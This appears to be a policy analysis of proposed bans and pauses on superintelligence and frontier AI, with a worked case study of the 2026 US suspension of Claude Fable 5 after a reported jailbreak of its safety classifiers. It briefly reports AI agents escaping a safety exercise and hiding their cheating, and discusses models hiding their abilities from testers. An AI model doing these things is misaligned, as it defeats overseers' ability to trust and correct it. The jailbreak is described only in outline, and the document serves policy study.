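FLI also organised the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which sets conditions for ending a ban instead of an end date. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and there is strong public support. Scher and colleagues report that the statement had tens of thousands of signatories in late 2025. Their draft treaty for MIRI has a similarly open-ended condition for lifting restrictions.

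Both conditions must be met, so the public could keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied. The statement doesn't specify who would judge either condition. A legislature could ask a scientific panel to report on whether a consensus exists, and treat its own vote as the test of public support. A UN-backed scientific panel on AI might be suitable. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that this panel warned in September that current safeguards were "unravelling".

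More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. This would affect many more people than a ban on superintelligence because people use frontier models every day. Legislators would have to decide whether to halt only the training of new models or also the sale of existing ones.

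### Three rules in one bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a rule requiring approval before deployment, and each would end differently.

The permanent ban forbids anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach human level.

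The ban would also cover systems that might be on the way to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six "precursor" traits and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even inside a company. The traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Because the rule covers possession, it could apply to someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these traits.

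*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold would cover most frontier models since 2023. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI.

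After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public. This approval rule is the part of the bill closest to the argument for banning public use when safeguards are inadequate. The rule has no end date, but the restriction on each model would end once the department approves that model.

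Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. It quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has since dropped the quoted promise, which supports the sponsors' case for a law, because a company can't rewrite a statute. The sponsors also cite the Hugging Face incident, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors complain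 that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One of them, an OpenAI safety researcher, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. British legislators have a bill with a similar aim (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

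### Proposals that let development continue

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, has suggested wording that would let developers keep building narrow tools, along with systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Developers could build more capable general systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could control them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, quotes this wording with approval in Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

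Aguirre's wording puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives it a reason to do the safety research, because success would let it proceed. The wording is also clearer than the 2025 statement about who would judge that proof. A legislature would still have to define "high assurance", and the lack of such a definition also makes the companies' own frameworks hard to enforce.

In September 2026, Aguirre also asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, to halt work on AI that improves itself, and to keep out of its market any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. Keeping such companies out is a ban on public use. A small country with no AI industry could impose this ban, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign service.

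Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a plan that month for slowing AI down through international agreements of increasing difficulty. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons or allowing users to make them
- tests of models before release, possibly through a global standards body, for risks such as cyberattacks
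- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves

Amodei considers the first level the most feasible, yet it could keep some models from the public. If a developer can't stop users from getting real help with a biological weapon, a rule against "allowing users" to make one would require the developer to withhold the model. The second level would keep models from the public only if governments agreed that any model failing its tests could not go on sale. The speed limit would mostly affect work inside the companies.

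Other chief executives disagree about how much to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI supports "pacing" but says this does not mean stopping, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs went slightly further and promised to support international ways of deciding when development should "slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes a coordinated slowdown.

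On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) covers their appeal and the Sanders bill, which appeared the same day. The executives asked for much less than the bill would impose. According to Aguirre, they wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Two days earlier, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it in his UN speech.

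An older American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has received less attention but deals more directly with deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the penalty would be $1 million a day, and the law would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have to take part in the tests but wouldn't have to pass them, so a company could still release a model that did badly.

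| Proposal | Trigger | What it restricts | Exemptions | Enforcer | Penalty | Lifting condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | A system more powerful than GPT-4 | Training | Other AI work | Laboratories, then governments | None named | At least six months |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Development | None named | None named | None named | Scientific consensus and public support |
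| Sanders-Casar ban | Superintelligence or a precursor trait | Development and deployment, plus possession and funding for precursors | None in the summary | New federal department | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution | None |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Training with 10^25 operations | Development | Smaller systems | New federal department | Up to 20 years in prison, dissolution | Department staffed and rules set |
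| Sanders-Casar approval | An advanced system | Development and public deployment | Smaller systems | New federal department | Prison in some cases | Approval of each system |
| Aguirre's wording | General systems more capable than the exempt ones | Development | Narrow tools, systems well below the frontier | Independent authority | None named | Developer proves control |
| Amodei's speed limit | Recursive self-improvement | Pace of development | Slower progress | Governments that agree to it | For negotiation | None, since work continues |
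| Risk Evaluation Act | An advanced system | Deployment without testing | Smaller systems | Department of Energy | $1 million a day | Taking part in tests, or seven years |

### Defining what the ban covers

Before building or releasing a system, a developer needs to know whether a ban applies to it. *Superintelligence* is a poor legal term for this purpose because people define it by results that nobody has seen.

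The forum post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises bans on any AI that could lead to human extinction. If the outcome defines the offence, a court can't be sure that anyone has committed it until it is too late. The post recommends following nuclear agreements, which use measurable quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and prohibiting specific AI abilities, such as self-copying without help.

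The Sanders-Casar bill follows this advice only in part. It lists six precursor traits, but Reason points out that it defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. One trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already automate such research and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. If they are right, their bill would permanently ban products already in use, although Casar says he wants AI to produce medical breakthroughs.

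A court might read the clause more narrowly, but a company threatened with dissolution probably wouldn't risk relying on that. The clause's threshold is hard to apply. Reason cites a November estimate from METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could disagree about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

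A limit on training computation is easier to apply, because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts. But better training methods weaken any fixed limit over time, and according to the lawyer's post, company lawyers will probably find ways around it.

A better definition for a ban on public use would describe a test. Independent testers could compare novices using a model with novices who have only the internet, and the ban would apply if the model helped its users complete most of the steps for making a listed pathogen. A legislature could argue about the pathogen list and the pass mark, but a developer would know what the rule required. The Sanders-Casar trait of helping to design biological weapons could become a rule of this kind.

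Such a test gives developers a reason to make their models look weak. A company could train a model to do badly on the known questions, or leave out the software that brings out its full ability. The testers would therefore need to write their own questions and retrain the model. Even then, a model that detects the test might hide what it can do.

The penalties should also depend on how clear the definition is. The lawyer's post proposes strict liability, under which a company is guilty even if it took every precaution. The Sanders-Casar bill requires at least recklessness for criminal penalties, and Reason argues that even this goes too far. Strict liability is reasonable for a fine when the limit is as clear as 8 kilograms of plutonium, but it would be unfair to imprison someone for failing to guess what "could lead to" superintelligence.

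### Choosing who certifies safety

The Sanders-Casar bill gives the decision to a new cabinet-level department, with a board of AI experts to advise it. The department's staff would understand the subject and have the power to refuse approval. But the president would choose the head of the department, so the standard for safety could change after an election.

Forkast News reports that all 20 members of the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles in early September 2026, which recommend using existing industry regulators instead of creating new ones for AI. That works for an AI system that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator already knows what a safe diagnosis looks like. It works less well for a model that can also write software and explain virology, because no existing regulator is responsible for all three and some body would have to make the final decision about the whole model.

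Amodei's plan would put independent evaluators inside the companies, with offices, access badges and "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to this. Evaluators who watch the work every day should notice problems that a short test would miss. But they may come to depend on the company's goodwill, and under a voluntary scheme the company can end their access. A law could fix this by keeping the evaluators inside the companies but having them report to a regulator that can stop a release. California may move in this direction before Congress does. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

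PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes analysts and former government evaluators who suspect that the two companies, in calling for safety rules, are seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. The companies have a financial motive. ABC News reported that both were heading towards enormous stock market listings, and rules based on what they already do would cost them less than they would cost their rivals.

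The companies' defenders can point out that the companies have asked for mandatory national requirements and outsiders in their offices. OpenAI also postponed its listing while it worked on safety. Altman conceded that safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs", so the companies would give something up. A slowdown may need government involvement, because competitors that agree to produce less can break antitrust law.

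None of this establishes the companies' motives, but legislators don't need to know them. It is more useful to check whether a proposal would let someone else block a release over the company's objections. The Sanders-Casar department would have that power, whereas Amodei's evaluators don't. Responding to the idea of letting companies choose their own risk tolerance, Casar said this "is not how this works in any other industry".

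### An end date or a condition

A ban with a fixed end date, like the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, ends whether or not the danger has passed. A ban that ends only when a condition is met can last indefinitely, and California's moratorium on new reactors has lasted 50 years this way. Which problem is worse depends on the harm. Ending a ban too early is worse if the model would give its users lasting access to a mass-casualty weapon, but a ban that never ends probably does more damage if the main danger is bad advice that a company can quickly correct.

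An end date also changes which side benefits from blocking legislation. In the United States, either chamber of Congress or the president can usually stop a new law. Supporters of a ban with no end date therefore need only one of the three to prevent repeal, but if the ban has an end date, its opponents need only one to prevent renewal. The federal assault weapons ban ended this way in 2004, when Congress let it lapse after ten years.

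A ban is more likely to lapse if it must be renewed often. Suppose a legislature has a 90% chance of renewing a ban each time it votes. With a vote every year, the ban has about a 66% chance of lasting five years, because it must be renewed four times. With a vote every six months, it must be renewed nine times, and the chance falls to about 39%. A short renewal period is sensible when new evidence arrives quickly, but the legislature should expect the developer to lobby before every vote.

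Sanders has also proposed a moratorium that only Congress could end. A bill he introduced in March 2026 would stop data centre construction until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a further requirement that the new law expressly end the moratorium. Congress can repeal any law, so this requirement adds little beyond stopping companies from arguing that a weaker AI law had already ended the moratorium. Data centre companies could do nothing to meet it except lobby Congress to pass such a law.

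The Sanders-Casar pause depends on a department that doesn't exist yet, and requiring it to be "fully staffed" could let politicians influence how long the pause lasts. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013 because opponents wanted to change the agency first. Senators who liked the AI pause could prolong it by blocking confirmations in the same way. A president who disliked it could fill the posts in a few months and issue weak rules. In both cases, the length of the pause would have little to do with whether AI had become safer. The approval rule that follows the pause reduces the damage from an early end if the department takes the rule seriously.

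The Risk Evaluation Act has a better transition to permanent oversight. The law would lapse after seven years, but the text on Congress.wiki requires the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for it within 360 days, based on the test results. Congress would have about six years to act on the plan before the law lapsed.

A ban on public use of one model could expire after six months unless the regulator published evidence that the danger remained, and end earlier if the developer passed a test described in the order. The regulator would have to decide on the developer's evidence within, say, 30 days, and a court could enforce that deadline. If the regulator missed it, the model should stay banned if the feared harm is mass death, but return to public use if the harm is minor. A broader ban would need more time, but the law could still require the regulator to report regularly on whether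 the condition for ending it was achievable and who was working on it.

### Too broad, too soon or too late?

Marcus opposes the Sanders-Casar bill even though he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and has supported a federal AI agency since 2023. He objects that the ban is permanent, covers too much research and would bind only the United States. He also calls it naive about how hard AI abilities are to measure, and thinks it focuses on hypothetical disasters and neglects the harm AI does now.

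He wrote this on 3 September, the day the sponsors announced the bill and almost three weeks before they introduced it. The text they introduced strengthens his complaint about breadth, because the precursor traits cover much more than superintelligence. His complaint about hypothetical risks is weaker, because the sponsors also cite real break-ins and the approval rule would let the department consider any danger a model posed.

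The more important dispute is whether the ban should be permanent. A future Congress could repeal it, but until then a developer that had solved the safety problem would gain nothing by proving it. Aguirre's wording avoids this by setting a condition for ending the ban. The sponsors might answer that a condition encourages companies to keep building towards the forbidden system and to lobby for a lenient judge of whether they have met it. That argument is strongest if nobody will be able to control superintelligence for decades. It is a weak reason to ban a chatbot permanently, because the chatbot's faults may be fixable within months.

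The sponsors respond to the charge that the ban would be unilateral by saying that their bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. But the domestic rules would apply regardless of what other countries did. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Fears of losing a race to China are less relevant to a ban on public use.

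Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the 2023 letter for a different reason. He has argued that regulating superhuman AI is premature because nobody has a design for it yet, just as engineers could not have made jet airliners safe before anyone had invented the jet engine. He favors regulating particular products but not research.

If LeCun is right that superintelligence is far away, banning superintelligence itself would do little harm, because nobody can build it yet. The harm would come from the parts of a bill that affect existing technology, such as the precursor traits and the limit on training. His argument is therefore a better reason to narrow the Sanders-Casar bill than to reject every ban. It was also more persuasive in 2023, before AI systems were speeding up AI research and breaking out of tests. It is a very weak argument against withholding a finished model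 that testers have found dangerous, because that model's design already exists.

Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads ControlAI, takes the opposite view in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". But urgency is a reason to prefer a narrow law, which is usually quicker to pass than a sweeping one. Casar seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Reason reports that in November he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes. The larger bill uses that term once without defining it, so the skinny bill would still need a definition.

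### What the public supports

FLI published a poll of 2,000 American adults with its October 2025 statement. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. An organisation campaigning for a ban commissioned the poll, so the wording may be slanted, but that alone would not easily explain such a large gap.

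The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who want a conditional one, so it doesn't show whether the public prefers the Sanders-Casar ban or Aguirre's wording. It also measures support for banning superintelligence, which respondents didn't have. Chatbot users would lose nothing today under that ban, but a ban on public use would take away something they may use every week.

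The March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gives better information about that loss. Many users would have given up AI for a month for very little money, but a minority valued it highly. Most users might therefore put up little resistance to a ban on all chatbots, while a minority, including many who use AI at work, might resist fiercely. However, the respondents were accepting money for a voluntary break, and some might object more strongly to a government order.

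People also worry about AI for reasons that these bans wouldn't address. Fortune cites a 2026 poll in which Americans had grown more concerned over the past year about AI's environmental effects. Someone who dislikes AI because of its electricity use might support a moratorium on data centres but have no view on whether a model helps with pathogens. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have both campaigned against data centres, so people from different parties can oppose AI without agreeing on what to ban.

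A government that polls the public about a proposed ban on public AI use should name the model or class of models it would ban, describe what people could use instead and state how long the ban would last. Far more people might support withdrawing one dangerous model for three months than banning every chatbot until scientists agree that AI is safe.

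## A worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The case suits the proportionality test because it is over and concerned one hosted model and one reported fault.

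### Nineteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5's most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked each exchange for misuse. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

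A jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a range of harmful tasks. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic disclosed both results at launch and conceded that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

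On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the company's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. White House officials had suggested that Jassy contact Bessent when they spoke to him on a call about something else. According to Digital Today, the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient. An Anthropic source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

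Anthropic did not take the two models down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. On 30 June the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

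### Were the safeguards inadequate?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

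Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account needs outside support, and it has some. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter against the order, though few of them had probably seen Amazon's report. Anthropic's own account also later became slightly less favourable to the company. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), from the night of the shutdown, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and no exploit code.

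Administration officials described a much worse problem, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the underlying model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two accounts are incompatible. Amazon's report and the government's tests could show which is right, but neither appears to be public.

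The order's treatment of Mythos 5 is also hard to explain. Its users already had the cyber abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Officials may have been worried about who its users were. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the lab quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told Semafor the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

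If the concern was China, the inadequate safeguard was the vetting of Mythos users, and improving Fable 5's classifiers would not have fixed it. If it was the jailbreak, there is little public evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous.

### Did withdrawing one model reduce the risk?

The order was extremely effective as enforcement. Less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, nobody outside Anthropic could use the model in any country. When Italy banned ChatGPT, people could get round the block with a VPN because the service was still running elsewhere. That wasn't possible with Fable 5, and customers couldn't run it themselves because they didn't have its weights. The order worked so well because the developer was an American company that obeyed it, and Lutnick could not have done the same to Kimi K2.7.

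The effect on risk is much less clear. Anthropic says that, in its tests, other public models found the flaws without a jailbreak. If those tests were right, anyone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have got it from another model the same evening, so the technique added almost no risk and removing Fable 5 did almost nothing to reduce the risk.

The suspension did more to reduce a danger that nobody had demonstrated, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and such a jailbreak might have given strangers that ability. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models a threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The suspension almost entirely removed the risk of such a jailbreak for 19 days, but nobody knows how large that risk was, and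 there is no public evidence that the suspension stopped an attack.

The quick shutdown of Fable 5 is not evidence that a government could enforce a ban on all public AI. Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor within minutes, so they had little reason to evade the order, and the government didn't have to deal with foreign services or downloaded models.

### Could the order have been narrower?

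The order's terms were narrower than a ban, since they would have let Americans keep using Fable 5. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect at once. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

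The total shutdown was intentional. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The government used export law because it had few alternatives. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation on new models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no tool except private letters to individual companies.

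Export law was a poor basis for the suspension. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two provisions Lutnick cited is about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The Commerce Department had also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 stating that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

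The government could have replied that a model is different because a rival can copy much of its ability by collecting its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule doesn't cover the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The one customer lawsuit ended before a court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

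The government's second letter is the best evidence that a narrower order was possible. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's exemption for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick could have exempted at least Anthropic's foreign employees on 12 June, along with any Mythos users the government already trusted.

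A narrower order for Fable 5 is harder to design. Anthropic might have made the classifiers far more sensitive for a few weeks and sent nearly all programming requests to Opus 4.8. This would have frustrated programmers but left the model available for other work. It might not have been as effective as the suspension, though, because Amazon's technique had already got past the classifiers once.

The administration says it tried something milder. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained no details. Whoever is right, the eventual repair took more than two weeks, so withdrawal was the only demand Anthropic could have met within the 90-minute deadline.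 By comparison, European authorities can give a company up to 15 working days to correct a risky AI system.

Under the necessity test, one can therefore defend briefly suspending Fable 5 while experts studied Amazon's report, but not withdrawing Mythos 5 from trusted defenders because of a jailbreak they didn't need.

### Who lost what

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them lost little when it was suspended, because they had used it for less than four days and kept all of the company's other models. Subscribers missed more than a week of an offer that included Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, but Anthropic gave them limited use of it for another week in July.

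Some users lost much more. In its complaint, Legion called the damage to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its developers were in Canada, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models. This was a bad result for a safety measure, because the institute had come closest to finding a universal jailbreak.

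Foreign companies learned that another country's government could switch off their software without warning or appeal. Birchall (2026) found in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* that European executives were reconsidering their dependence on American suppliers, though few had a comparable alternative. The worry seems to have faded. By August, price and performance mattered more to customers than politics, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

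Economists measured the total cost of Italy's ban, but nobody appears to have done the same for this suspension. The invented figures used earlier for withdrawing one model allow a rough estimate. If 30 million Americans each valued Fable 5 at $6 a month more than the next-best model, 19 days without it cost them about $115 million. A severe cyberattack, by OpenAI's definition, does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At $200 billion, the suspension was worth its cost if it reduced the chance of such an attack by at least one in 1,700. This estimate leaves out foreign users, businesses like Legion and the flaws that defenders didn't find, but it shows why a short suspension of a new model can pass the balance test on weak evidence.

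### What Anthropic did to get the model back

The letter of 12 June applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026). The government published no conditions for lifting the order, whereas Italy's regulator had given OpenAI nine within two weeks of its ban. Anthropic had to find out what the government would accept by sending engineers to Washington and proposing changes. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, rejected its first proposals.

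The fix was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that it can test both before release
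- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The classifier addressed the jailbreak in Amazon's report. The commitments mostly concern future models and jailbreaks, so they did little to make Fable 5 itself safer on 1 July. Neither the classifier nor the commitments could rule out an undiscovered universal jailbreak. If officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, as press accounts suggested during the talks, they didn't get them.

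In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick refers only to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Outsiders can't tell how much the classifier, the commitments or the improved relationship contributed to the decision. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

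Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the last two, because the company described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. An agreed scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have given both sides the same criteria for judging the jailbreak.

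### The case for acting first

In April, Anthropic had decided that the public should not have a model this good at hacking. By June, Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and those abilities, and Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, reported a hole in them. Amazon had a financial reason to keep quiet, which made its warning more credible. At least five other companies also called officials.

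Officials could not know that Friday how serious the flaw was. Suspending access would deprive users of a new product for a few weeks, but if the flaw was serious, leaving the model on over the weekend could let attackers collect working exploits that they would keep after it was switched off. Anthropic was sure the problem was minor, but Boeing and the FAA had also been confident in the 737 MAX between its two crashes. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the report.

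There was also good reason for some secrecy, since publishing the technique would have taught it to others. All this makes a strong case for a suspension lasting days, but it doesn't explain why the government could not say, even afterwards, what standard Fable 5 had failed.

### No reasons and no standard

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". AI Village, one of the groups that drafted the open letter, similarly accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states may regulate AI companies, and asks for a more transparent process. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, called the order a "standardless export letter".

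On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability and what would restore access. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as required. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

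The government gave no reasons for the order, so people supplied their own. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models and labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute, and the government's willingness to restore access within three weeks is some evidence for that. But Jassy had told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern, and only Anthropic received an order. Publishing a standard and applying it to every company would have been the best way to address the suspicion.

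Anthropic's most serious objection was that the same test would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is correct if one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify withdrawal, because every current model has narrow jailbreaks. The administration seems to have used a less strict test, covering only models at or above the level of Mythos, and it let Fable 5 return with a still imperfect safeguard. Frontier releases continued, although OpenAI first limited its next model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Anthropic's forecast was wrong, but it could not have known that on 12 June, when nobody had told it what the test was.

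The government also missed the chance to object before the launch on 9 June, when no one would have lost a model they were already using. Anthropic had notified it several times about the planned launch and said the government had given explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's commitment to earlier testing makes such an objection easier next time, but the arrangement is still voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies which ignore it know the bureau has other "tools at our disposal".

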